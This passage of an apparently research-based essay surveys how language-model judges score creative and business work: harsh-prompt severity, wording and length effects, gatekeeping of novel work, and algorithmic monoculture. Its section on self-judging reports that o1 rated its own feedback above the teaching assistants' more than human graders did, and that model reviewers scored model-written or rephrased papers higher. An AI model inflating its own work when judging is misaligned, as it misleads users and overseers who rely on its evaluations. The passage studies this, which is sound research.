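| Summaries, human ratings | 4.29 | | | |
| Summaries, ordinary prompt | 3.94 | 0.458 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Summaries, strict judge | 3.67 | 0.447 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The strict role lowered the essay scores by 0.6 points and left their ranking almost unchanged. Nearly all of the extra error on the essays came from this drop in scores. The ranking of the summaries didn't improve either, but the ordinary prompt for that task already included the phrase "strict and consistent evaluator", so it is a weaker test of the strict role's effect.

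Users sometimes ask a model to play both a harsh critic and a supporter and then reconcile the two. Song and colleagues tested a version in which a strict and a lenient judge read each other's scores and reasons over several rounds. The final scores were closer to the strict judge's than a simple average would have been, and the rank correlation for the essays dropped to 0.42, lower than with a single ordinary request.

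A model can also seem to judge better when it has only become harsher. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked eight models to rate from 0 to 3 how relevant a passage was to a search query. The requests ranged from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential. Most models' ratings barely changed. When the request was neutral, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored passages 0.54 points higher than people did. It became stricter at both extremes, and its agreement with people rose from a kappa of 0.43 to about 0.48.

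Zhang and Li attribute such changes to severity. If a judge's average differs from people's by Δ, and a new wording moves its average by *D*, the gap between them changes by

$$A = |\Delta + D| - |\Delta|$$

A wording that lowers scores by 0.2 points brings DeepSeek, which scores higher than people do, 0.2 points closer to them, but it would move a judge that was already 0.1 points too strict another 0.2 points away. Across seven of the models, agreement with people tended to rise as the gap between the model's scores and theirs shrank. The quality of the search rankings hardly changed, although some passages swapped places. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more than twice as much reasoning when the request was rude, and agreed with people least. The rude requests also discouraged explanations, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of tone.

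To tell whether harsh wording improves a model's ranking or only lowers its scores, a researcher needs works whose merits are already known, scored under both wordings. If the harsh wording improves judgment, the rank correlation with the known merits should rise. If it only makes the model stricter, the scores fall but the rank correlation stays the same, and adding the average drop back to every score restores the original level of agreement. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) treats rank correlation as the only useful measure of a model's accuracy, since anyone can rescale the scores afterwards. A funder with many applications can rely on that measure, but the novelist has only one manuscript. She could also ask the model for brutal honesty about a few chapters from her writing group, including one that everybody admires. If the admired chapter also gets a 4,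 her own 4 is a weak reason to give up.

Some judges do need to be stricter. All five OpenAI models that Huang and colleagues tested as graders of research plans wrongly passed more points than they wrongly failed. But if a judge becomes stricter without changing how it ranks submissions, each rejection is less informative, because the judge rejects more good submissions as well as more bad ones. The next table shows the effect of changing only the severity of a judge whose scores correlate with success at 0.5, assuming normal distributions. As before, 9% of ventures succeed and the founder needs another $20,000.

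| Severity | Failures rejected | Successes missed | Chance of success after a rejection | Break-even value of success | Chance of success after a positive verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40% | 8% | 2.0% | $1 million | 13% |
| Moderate | 80% | 42% | 5.0% | $400,000 | 22% |
| Harsh | 95% | 74% | 7.2% | $280,000 | 34% |

A founder whose company would be worth $500,000 should stop if the lenient judge rejects her plan, but continue if the harsh judge rejects it. Someone who asks for brutal honesty should therefore give less weight to a rejection and more weight to praise.

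### Repeating the question and changing the format

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000, at least three times each. Averaging one or two runs made each model's scores reasonably repeatable, with a dependability of at least 0.80 on a scale where 1 means that repeated scores always match. Averaging did not make the scores accurate, and the most lenient and harshest models still differed by 219 points on average, although every model's correlation with human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56.

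Repetition removes only the part of the error that changes from one run to the next. If a single score correlates with human scores at *r* and has dependability φ, an average over unlimited runs would correlate at

$$r_\infty = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\varphi}}$$

If *r* is 0.50 and φ is 0.80, this is 0.56, so endless repetition would raise the share of correctly ordered pairs from 67% to 69%.

Sunkavalli tested whether paraphrasing a scoring rubric changed how models ranked from harshest to most lenient. About 5% of pairs of models switched order when the rubric was in Portuguese, and about 22% when it was in English. Scores also shifted by up to 133 points between versions of a model, so a manuscript could seem to improve between spring and autumn because the developer had updated the model. Having a model score 30 to 100 essays with known human grades, then adjusting its scores for the difference,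 corrected most of the error that could be corrected this way, but models still disagreed about individual essays.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also changed when researchers reversed the order of a rubric's levels, relabelled the scores or supplied a different reference answer. Listing the best score first, or using letters instead of numbers, made the judges more reliable. The test that swapped pairs of creative texts showed that order matters in comparisons too. In one of Zhang and Li's tests, one deferential phrasing cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's agreement with people from 0.45 to 0.27, but two equally polite phrasings did not have this effect. A general rule about politeness would not have predicted this difference, so users who want to know whether a verdict depends on the wording have to try several wordings.

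### Longer and smoother text

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality*, studied 4,813 unusual uses for a shoe or a fork, suggested by 81 psychology students and ChatGPT-4o. The students spoke their ideas aloud, and ChatGPT-4o tended to add detail to its own. In an example from an earlier study, a model proposed a "portable Zen garden" and described the sand, the pebbles and the toothpick rake. The researchers had ChatGPT-4o rate the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, then shortened each idea to its core and had the model rate it again.

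| Source of the ideas | Human raters, full text | ChatGPT-4o, full text | ChatGPT-4o, core idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.99 | 3.49 | 2.06 |
| More creative students | 2.11 | 3.07 | 2.78 |
| Less creative students | 1.96 | 2.37 | 2.04 |

When given the full text, ChatGPT-4o rated its own ideas as the most original. After the text was cut, its average score for them fell by 1.43 points, and it scored the more creative students well above itself. Two systems trained to score originality also ranked ChatGPT-4o first before the cut, but their scores for it fell by only 0.10 and 0.29 points.

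The human raters had ranked the more creative students first when they read the full text, so shortening the ideas brought the model's ranking closer to theirs. But they never rated the shortened ideas. Some of the deleted detail may have been part of what made an idea clever, in which case a lower score was partly deserved. The human averages were also very close together, because 94% of the ratings were a 2. Even so, the model gave detail far more weight than the people did. A founder who asks an assistant to expand a one-page plan to ten pages could get a higher score for innovation without adding any new ideas.

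Models' scores for research papers also vary with length and the inclusion of figures. In *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark of automated reviewing, models gave higher scores to longer manuscripts, a pattern that did not match human reviewers' scores. Alharbi found that including a paper's figures raised one model's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points on average for both rejected and accepted papers, so it did little to help the model distinguish between them.

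Length can't fully explain the scores, because the model-written papers in *LLM-REVal* were shorter than the human ones and still scored higher. In a further experiment, the researchers had a model rephrase human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. Model reviewers gave higher scores to papers with more rephrased paragraphs. *Style over Substance?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which reviewers scored several versions of each paper that differed only in language. Style affected scores in the same direction when the researchers changed the reviewing instructions, so a more careful prompt may not remove the effect.

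### A model judging its own feedback

The novelist might also show an AI assistant two critiques, one from her tutor and one of its own, and ask which to trust. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison in a programming course. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 student answers, and three researchers scored all of it out of 10 without knowing who had written it. o1 averaged 8.5, while the teaching assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, with two of the nine above o1.

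When o1 scored the same feedback with the same rubric, it rated its own feedback higher than the researchers had and the teaching assistants' lower. The researchers also thought o1's feedback was better on average, but o1 exaggerated the gap. It underrated the assistants mainly on how well they acknowledged what a student had got right and guided the next attempt. The researchers had practised scoring together beforehand and o1 had not, which could explain some of the disagreement, but probably not why the errors favoured o1.

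This bias may be weaker when someone can check the answer. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models decided whether to accept corrections that a checking program had confirmed were good. Models rejected 15% of the corrections to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20% of the corrections to those drafts, a difference that could be due to chance. The bias may therefore matter less when the two critiques differ over a diagnosis, which the novelist can check, than when they differ over a verdict, such as whether the ending works.

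## Whether experts and models underrate unconventional work

In 1944 T. S. Eliot, then a director of the publisher Faber and Faber, turned down George Orwell's *Animal Farm*. His letter praised the writing, but he found the book's political point of view unconvincing. Half a century later, eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter novel, according to Salganik and Watts, or 12, according to Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss—it’s your co-workers*. Bessemer Venture Partners, an American venture capital firm, publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies it declined to fund. The list includes eBay, which a partner dismissed as a market for stamps, coins and comic books, and Google, whose founders the same partner avoided meeting while they were working in his friend's garage.

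These stories are mixed evidence that gatekeepers cannot recognise original work, though people often tell them to show this. Eliot saw how good Orwell's book was, and the Bessemer partner never learned enough about Google to judge it.

### What famous rejections leave out

Nobody remembers the rejected works that deserved rejection. Bessemer's list leaves out the companies it declined that went on to fail, and no newspaper runs a story about a dull novel that 12 publishers turned down. The famous cases therefore prove that gatekeepers miss successes, but not how often. Suppose a publisher rejects 10,000 manuscripts and one becomes a bestseller elsewhere. If the publisher bought nine other bestsellers in the same period, it missed 10% of them. If it bought none, it missed them all. The anecdote is the same in both cases. (A great novel that every publisher rejected is missing from the anecdotes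 too, so they could also make gatekeepers look better than they are.)

A long run of rejections is also weaker evidence against a book than it seems. Suppose each literary agent takes on one in ten of the publishable novels she sees, because of her taste and workload, and never takes an unpublishable one. If agents decide independently, 31% of publishable novels would be rejected by 11 agents in a row. Eleven rejections would therefore reduce the odds that a novel is publishable to about a third of what they were. If the agents share the same tastes, the odds would fall by less, because the later rejections add little new information.

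### Following the rejected papers

To find out how often a gatekeeper rejects good work, researchers have to follow everything it rejected. Siler, Lee and Bero did this in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (2014) for 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*, in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946. Other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts, or 80%, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014).

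On average, the accepted papers received more citations than the rejected ones. Papers that the journals rejected after review also received more citations than those that editors rejected without review. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Picking 62 of the 819 published papers at random would have caught about one of the 14 on average, and would have missed all of them about a third of the time. So the result doesn't show that editors were biased against the most influential papers, but it does suggest that they had little ability to spot them. Assuming normal distributions, if the journals' decisions had correlated with later citations at 0.3, they would have accepted about three of the 14 on average and missed them all only about 2% of the time.

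Siler and colleagues suggest that leading journals may be more likely to reject unconventional research. Citation counts can't test this because they don't show which papers were unconventional. A paper can attract thousands of citations by describing a useful method without being a breakthrough. Editors also reject good papers that suit a specialist journal better.

Studies of other journals suggest that most rejected work is not underrated. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that rejected manuscripts received, on average, 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. In *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts*, manuscripts that a social simulation journal rejected and other journals published averaged 13.7 citations, compared with 34.4 for the papers it accepted. Lower visibility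 can't fully explain the gap, since 57% of the rejected manuscripts appeared in journals with a higher impact factor (a measure of how often a journal's recent papers are cited).

### The penalty for novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured novelty directly. They worked with an American medical school that was awarding grants for research on hormone-related diseases. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals, and 142 members of the school's faculty each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals for likely impact on a scale from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

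A librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard vocabulary for medical research. The researchers then checked every pair of keywords against a database of about 21 million articles, and rated a proposal as more novel if a larger share of its pairs had never appeared together. They estimated that, other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points below the least novel one, or about one standard deviation of the scores. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. When novelty was low, a small increase raised the score.

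The size of this penalty is uncertain. Without adjustments for other differences between proposals, it was only 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, references, figures and the applicant's publication record, and found that further adjustments made little difference. But they had the necessary data for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. That is roughly 50 proposals, at about 14 scores each, which is a small sample for so many adjustments. The experiment also could not randomize how novel a proposal was, only who read it.

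Reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, which gives firmer evidence about expertise. Those whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think close experts see more of a proposal's flaws. If they are right, a harsh review from a specialist is partly a sign that the specialist understood the work.

Reviewers may have been right to mark novel proposals down. Boudreau and colleagues did not observe what became of the research, and they acknowledge that novel work may simply have worse prospects on average. The founder's decision depends heavily on which is true. Take the moderately severe judge from the previous section, which misses 42% of successes. Suppose the judge also scores unconventional plans one standard deviation lower than their prospects deserve:

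| | Conventional plan | Unconventional plan |
|---|---|---|
| Successes missed | 42% | 82% |
| Chance of success before the verdict | 9% | 9% |
| Chance of success after a rejection | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Break-even value of success, if going on costs $20,000 | $400,000 | $260,000 |

A rejection from this judge is only slight evidence against an unconventional founder's plan. But if unconventional plans really are as weak as their scores suggest, the low score is accurate and she should take it seriously.

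### Novel papers and late recognition

*Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) tracked 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001, in every discipline, to see how novel work fared after publication. It classed papers as novel if they combined earlier knowledge in ways no previous paper had, and about 11% qualified. The odds of a highly novel paper being among the most cited 1% were 40% higher than for a comparable paper that wasn't novel.

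In their first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They overtook the others from the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers did worse than others for five years and pulled clearly ahead only after nine. VoxEU's *Bias against novelty in science* also reports that the extra citations came from other fields and that novel papers had no advantage in their own. A reviewer from the author's own field may therefore have trouble seeing a novel paper's value.

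Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that editors at leading journals resist novel work. But an impact factor counts citations over only about two years, and an editor who wanted to raise it would have been right to prefer conventional papers. The editors may therefore have predicted citations correctly, but over too short a period.

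The 40% advantage raises the chance of a top-1% paper only from 1% to about 1.4%. It can arise even if novel papers are no better on average, because their citation counts vary more and so more of them end up at both extremes. If the logarithms of citation counts follow a normal distribution, a 6% wider spread is enough to produce the whole advantage. Novel work then has the same average prospects but a better chance of a huge success, which matters most where payoffs are as skewed as they are for startups. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that reviewers noticed this, as reviewers' scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than their scores for others.

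The delay in recognising novel work complicates several tests of language models. In the test on finance papers, GPT-4o's originality scores did not detectably predict publication within two years. If recognition is also delayed in finance, even a judge that identified originality perfectly could have failed that test. SciJudge, the model trained to predict citations, learned partly from papers that had been out for only a short time, so it may have learned to rank highly novel papers low.

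### Creators and managers

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, studied who best forecasts the success of novel ideas. He had 339 circus professionals, including both creators of acts and their managers, predict how popular new acts would be. He then compared their forecasts with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members, a figure given by Roberto (2016) in *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*.

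Circus creators forecast the success of other people's novel acts more accurately than managers did, but they were no more accurate than managers about their own. Managers did no better than observers with no circus background. Creators whose weak ideas had succeeded in the past had less of an advantage, perhaps because they had learned the wrong lesson from lucky successes.

Berg's explanation is that creators both generate and evaluate ideas, while managers only evaluate them. Wharton's *Funded Phd Research* reports that a laboratory experiment supported this. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* quotes Berg as concluding that people's forecasts of new ideas are likely to get worse, or at best stay the same, as they learn more about their field. These results come from people watching videos of circus acts, so they may not apply to companies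 or novels. If they do, the meal-kit founder should trust other founders' opinions of her plan more than an investor's or her own.

A language model asked for a verdict is in the manager's position, because it evaluates an idea without having tried to produce one. A user could first ask it to invent several rival plans and then to rank hers among them. Berg's explanation suggests that this would improve the model's forecasts, but whether it would is an open question.

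### Testing models on original work

In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that a model judge recognised only 2% of the film plots they had labelled creative. The figure depends heavily on the labels and the pass mark.

The researchers labeled 150 plots written by people "creative" and 150 written by a language model "uncreative." When they showed people 100 pairs with one plot of each kind, a majority found the human plot more creative in 88 of them. The labels are still imperfect, because many plots by people are conventional. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, discussed each plot's strengths and weaknesses, then scored its background, logic, development and originality from 1 to 5. Its instructions were to be a rigorous reviewer, and they defined a 4 for originality as "refreshingly different with clever elements." To count as creative, a plot needed at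 least a 4 for both logic and originality. Three of the human plots passed and none of the model-written ones did.

The judge was very strict, but it still scored human plots higher on average (2.69) than model-written ones (2.02). The table shows estimates of how often the judge would score a "creative" item above an "uncreative" one, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Material | Counted as creative | Counted as uncreative | Average scores | Pairs ordered correctly |
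|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots | Written by people | Written by models | 2.69 and 2.02 | 76% |
| Solutions to household problems | Unconventional use of objects | Conventional use | 3.02 and 2.60 | 62% |
| Introductions to research papers | Accepted by a conference | Rejected | 2.84 and 2.85 | 50% |

A pass mark of about 2.4 on these scores would have let through roughly 65% of the human plots and 25% of the others. The 2% is therefore mostly a result of strict judging and doesn't measure how likely a model is to recognise an original story. The result also differs from Tutone and colleagues' test, in which Llama scored model-written stories above human ones, so model judges evidently don't all prefer model-written fiction.

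The household problems are a better test of unconventional thinking, because both solutions work and differ mainly in how surprising they are. The judge did worse on them. It contradicted itself about 20% of the time when the question changed from whether a solution was conventional to whether it was unconventional. It also assessed 20 cases three times each and gave a consistent answer in only 40% of them, and more than half of those consistent answers were wrong.

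For the research papers, Lu and colleagues matched 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers on their reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation, so that the two groups would differ mainly in how much the papers contributed. The judge read only the introductions. It passed 42% of the accepted papers and 35% of the rejected ones, using a pass mark for soundness, presentation and contribution. But the conference's reviewers decided which papers counted as creative. If they penalised novelty, a judge that gave novelty proper credit would have scored worse for disagreeing with them.

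Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, is several generations old. Most of the newer models in the 2026 Kickstarter tournament picked out the two biggest successes, both unusual gadgets. This is only weak evidence of how newer models treat unconventional ventures, because the tournament was not designed to test that.

### Why a model might undervalue departures from the past

A language model learns to give high probability to text that resembles what people have already written. Kargupta and colleagues argue that models therefore favour frequent patterns and expected answers when they generate ideas. Judging is a different task, but the same tendency could explain why Llama tended to give lower scores to stories that were harder for it to predict.

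Unpredictable wording and unconventional ideas are different things, however. Lu and colleagues measured how hard each film plot was for a language model to predict. The human plots were slightly easier to predict than the model-written ones, and the two sets overlapped almost completely. A judge that marked down unpredictable text would therefore not have singled out the more creative plots.

A model may also have learned its standards from human gatekeepers, since its training text includes book reviews, investors' advice and referees' reports. If those reviewers, investors and referees undervalued new kinds of work, a model that imitates them well will do the same.

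A third possibility is that a model rejects good unconventional plans without being biased against them. It has many precedents for a meal-kit company and few for a new kind of company. Suppose 9% of plans succeed in both groups, but the model can tell good plans from bad only among the familiar ones. Its best estimate for every unfamiliar plan is then 9%. If it advises against any plan with odds that low, it will reject every unfamiliar plan, including those that would succeed, even though its probabilities are correct. These rejections reflect only the base rate, so a founder can't learn from them how good her particular plan is.

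### Could a model be fairer than a human gatekeeper?

Human judges have reasons to avoid unconventional work that are unrelated to its merits. An editor who buys a strange novel that flops has to explain the loss, but few people hear about a strange novel she rejects. A referee may want to protect a theory his reputation depends on. Reviewers also respond to status, as the experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed. A model has no career to protect, and a user can leave the author's name out of the request.

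This is a good argument for using models where such motives cause the harm, but Boudreau and colleagues' results suggest that these motives may not be the main cause. Their reviewers penalised novelty even though they did not know whose proposals they were reading. If reviewers had been protecting their territory, they should have been hardest on novel proposals close to their own work. The researchers found no such pattern, and the effect of closeness to a reviewer's field did not vary detectably with the reviewer's seniority. They attribute the penalty to the limits of expert knowledge, which works well inside a field but misleads people beyond it. Jennifer Mueller and colleagues showed in 2011 that when people feel uncertain, a hidden bias against creative ideas makes them worse at recognising such ideas. A model trained on past text could have the same limits as the experts, and could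 have absorbed the bias from the people who wrote the text.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers would need works whose novelty they had measured independently, scores from both people and models, and outcomes that nobody knew at the time of scoring. For each judge, they could then estimate

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,S + c\,N$$

where *P* is a work's chance of success, *S* is the judge's score and *N* is the work's novelty. If *c* is positive, novel works succeed more often than conventional works with the same score, so the judge underrates them. If *c* is zero, any penalty the judge applies is deserved.

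If career motives explain why unconventional work is underrated, *c* should be positive for human gatekeepers, shrink when they are anonymous and have nothing at stake, and be close to zero for models. If the cause is learning from past work, *c* should be positive for models too, and should grow as works get further from anything in their training data. Researchers could also train one model on reviewers' opinions and another on outcomes. If only the first model underrated novel work, the bias would have come from the reviewers' opinions.

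If 9% of novel works succeed, a test like this would need nearly 1,600 of them to collect 140 successes, enough for a rough estimate of how many a judge misses. It would need about as many conventional works for comparison. It would also take years, because Wang and colleagues' findings imply that *c* could be negative after three years and positive after ten, by which time the model would be long obsolete. A faster method would be to train a model only on text written before 2001 and have it score papers from that year, whose citations are already known. That model would have much less text to learn from than current models do, so a poor result could reflect its weakness as well as how far the new ideas were from what it had learned.

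## What happens when many people consult the same critic

Suppose five editors read a good novel, and each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject it about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), so it finds a publisher 92% of the time. If all five follow one model with the same 60% chance of error, the novel finds a publisher only 40% of the time. When many decisions rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

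Real editors' opinions fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. The table shows these intermediate cases, assuming that editors' opinions of good novels are normally distributed.

| Correlation between the editors' opinions | Chance that a good novel finds a publisher |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.75 | 64% |
| 1 | 40% |

An assistant can also keep a novel from reaching any editor. If it wrongly tells 60% of the novelists with good manuscripts to stop, and they all obey, five independent editors will publish 92% of the remaining 40%, or 37% of all the good novels. Separate advisers with the same error rate would stop as many novelists, but different ones. Suppose ten people each write a good novel of some new kind. Ten independent advisers, one for each novelist, would discourage all ten less than 1% of the time. A single adviser that scores that kind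 of book badly would discourage all of them, and asking it again would not help.

### A better judge can lead to worse choices

The shared model in these examples was no more accurate than the people it replaced. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even a more accurate shared model can make outcomes worse. They analyze two firms that each hire one candidate. Neither firm knows the candidates' true values, so each relies on a ranking with random errors. A firm can use its own ranking, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or a shared ranking that is more accurate but identical for both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

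The same thing can happen to two editors who will each buy one of three novels. Suppose the novels would sell 100,000, 50,000 and 0 copies. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, each pair of novels in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the editors and 2.15 for a language model, so that an editor ranks the best novel first 57% of the time and the model does so 59% of the time. An editor's average sales are then:

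| | Other editor uses her own judgment | Other editor uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| She uses her own judgment | 62,100 | 61,500 |
| She uses the model | 63,600 | 61,700 |

Each editor sells more books by using the model, whether or not the other editor uses it. But if both use it, each sells an average of 61,700 copies, fewer than the 62,100 each would sell if neither did.

This happens partly because, when two editors use the same model, the one who chooses second must take its second choice. If she ranked the novels herself, her first choice would often still be available, and a first choice is better on average than a second. An editor who adopts the model is also more likely to take the best novel, which leaves a worse selection for her rival. The editor has no reason to consider that loss when she decides whether to use the model.

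Kleinberg and Raghavan show that the paradox arises whenever the rankings meet two conditions. Let π and σ be independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the first and second choices in π. One condition is

$$E[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

which means that when the rankings disagree about first place, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm choosing second does better, on average, when the firm that chose first was less accurate. If both hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will adopt to their joint loss.

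The loss is usually small. It is 0.7% in the example above and about 4% in one of the paper's examples. In another of the paper's examples, with three firms, the average value fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing a judge makes no difference. A shared judge that is much more accurate than the editors would improve their choices overall. So the theorem shows that a shared judge can help each user and harm the group, but it doesn't show that this is typical.

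### Many publishers with limited lists

Sharing a judge can do much more harm when there are many firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which every firm has a fixed number of places and sees each applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to applicants whose scores pass a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. When firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so the highest score decides whether they are hired. With many firms, almost everyone gets a few lucky scores, so the highest score mostly reflects the applicant's true value. As a group, the firms hire almost only the best applicants, even if each firm's judgment is poor. When all the firms share one score, a single unlucky error leads every firm to reject the applicant.

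This result holds only if very large errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if such errors are common enough, a market of many independent judges comes to resemble a lottery.

They also dispute that monoculture shuts more people out. If the number of places is fixed, the same number of applicants miss out with or without it. Five editors who followed one model would all want the same few novels, and those who lost them to another editor would move down the list until their catalogues were full. The fall from 92% to 40% occurs only if editors keep a fixed standard and publish fewer books when they all agree. Otherwise, monoculture changes which novels they publish but not how many. It even helps the novelists they choose, because in Peng and Garg's model every applicant who gets a place under a shared judge gets their first choice.

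This objection is weaker for advice than for hiring. An assistant can encourage any number of people, so discouraging one novelist doesn't lead it to encourage another. Publishers will still fill their lists, but some of the better manuscripts may never reach them. The number of new companies isn't fixed, so if an assistant wrongly discourages the meal-kit founder, another founder won't necessarily take her place.

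A shared judge also makes persistence less useful. In a simulated job market described below, applicants who applied to 30 firms were about seven times as likely to find a job as those who applied to one if the firms had unrelated preferences, but only about twice as likely if all the firms used the same language model. Likewise, the novelist's 11 rejections would provide little more evidence about the manuscript than one rejection if every agent had relied on the same model.

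### How often different models make the same mistake

People can choose among several companies' assistants, so the danger depends on how similar the assistants' errors are. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

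| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes may be shared.

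Kim and colleagues also tested a task without correct answers, which is more like judging novels. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got an interview somewhere. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% of applicants got none. If all the firms had used one model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have picked the same quarter. In this simulation, using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused.

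However, 20 perfect judges would also have agreed and excluded 75% of applicants, so exclusion alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. For a smaller set of applicants, the researchers could compare the models' choices with human ratings. In this set, firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model, and the best when they used the latest models from different companies. The latest models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

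### Do shared forecasting errors spread to people?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Each model gave a probability for each question, and Spiro defined its error as that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro contrasts this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

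Part of that 0.77 comes from the definition, because subtracting the same outcome from two forecasts makes the results more alike. Suppose half the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Their forecasts have nothing in common, yet their errors correlate at

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.25^2} = 0.80$$

where the first 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. The three models had some skill, which makes this effect smaller, but it still inflates the correlation. The human range comes from earlier research, so a fair comparison would require the same calculation for people who answered the same questions.

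Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before that month with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. After he adjusted for this, the remaining shift towards the models' answers was too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.36).

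The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated, so it is weak evidence that nothing spread. As a stand-in for what people might have copied, it also used answers from models that did not exist in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters had little reason to copy a model, since the community's forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models (a Brier score of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model). A first-time novelist has no such record to rely on and may defer to a model more readily.

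### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can both get a question wrong because it is hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, apply this idea to Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data. They estimated how difficult each question was and calculated how often models would agree if agreement depended only on their accuracy and the difficulty of the questions. With this baseline, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

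This doesn't settle the matter, because the estimates of difficulty came from the models' own answers. If every model shares a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data, they found almost no excess agreement. It reappeared as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the supposedly hard questions. The researchers conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on the baseline, models and questions chosen, and that they cannot tell which explanation fits the leaderboard data.

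For an author, though, it may not matter why the judges agree. Suppose half of all good novels are easy to recognise and each editor rejects 30% of them, while the other half are hard to recognise and each editor rejects 90%. The average is still 60%. Even if the five editors judge each novel independently, all five reject 30% of good novels, instead of the 8% expected if every good novel had the same 60% chance of rejection. Nearly all of those rejected by all five are the hard ones. The explanation matters more to someone looking for a remedy, because a different kind of judge could help if the models share a blind spot but may fail too if the novels really are hard to recognise.

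### Can similar models give independent opinions?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several models trained on the same data can avoid all failing on the same case. They prove theorems about simple yes/no classifiers, but the distinction they draw is also useful for chat assistants.

Some errors come from chance events within training, and another run on the same data might avoid them. If each run has an independent 30% chance of misjudging a novel, five runs will all misjudge it only 0.2% of the time. Other errors come from the data. Suppose one good novel in 1,000 is of a certain unusual kind. A training set of *n* good novels then contains no example of it with probability

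$$(1 - 0.001)^n$$

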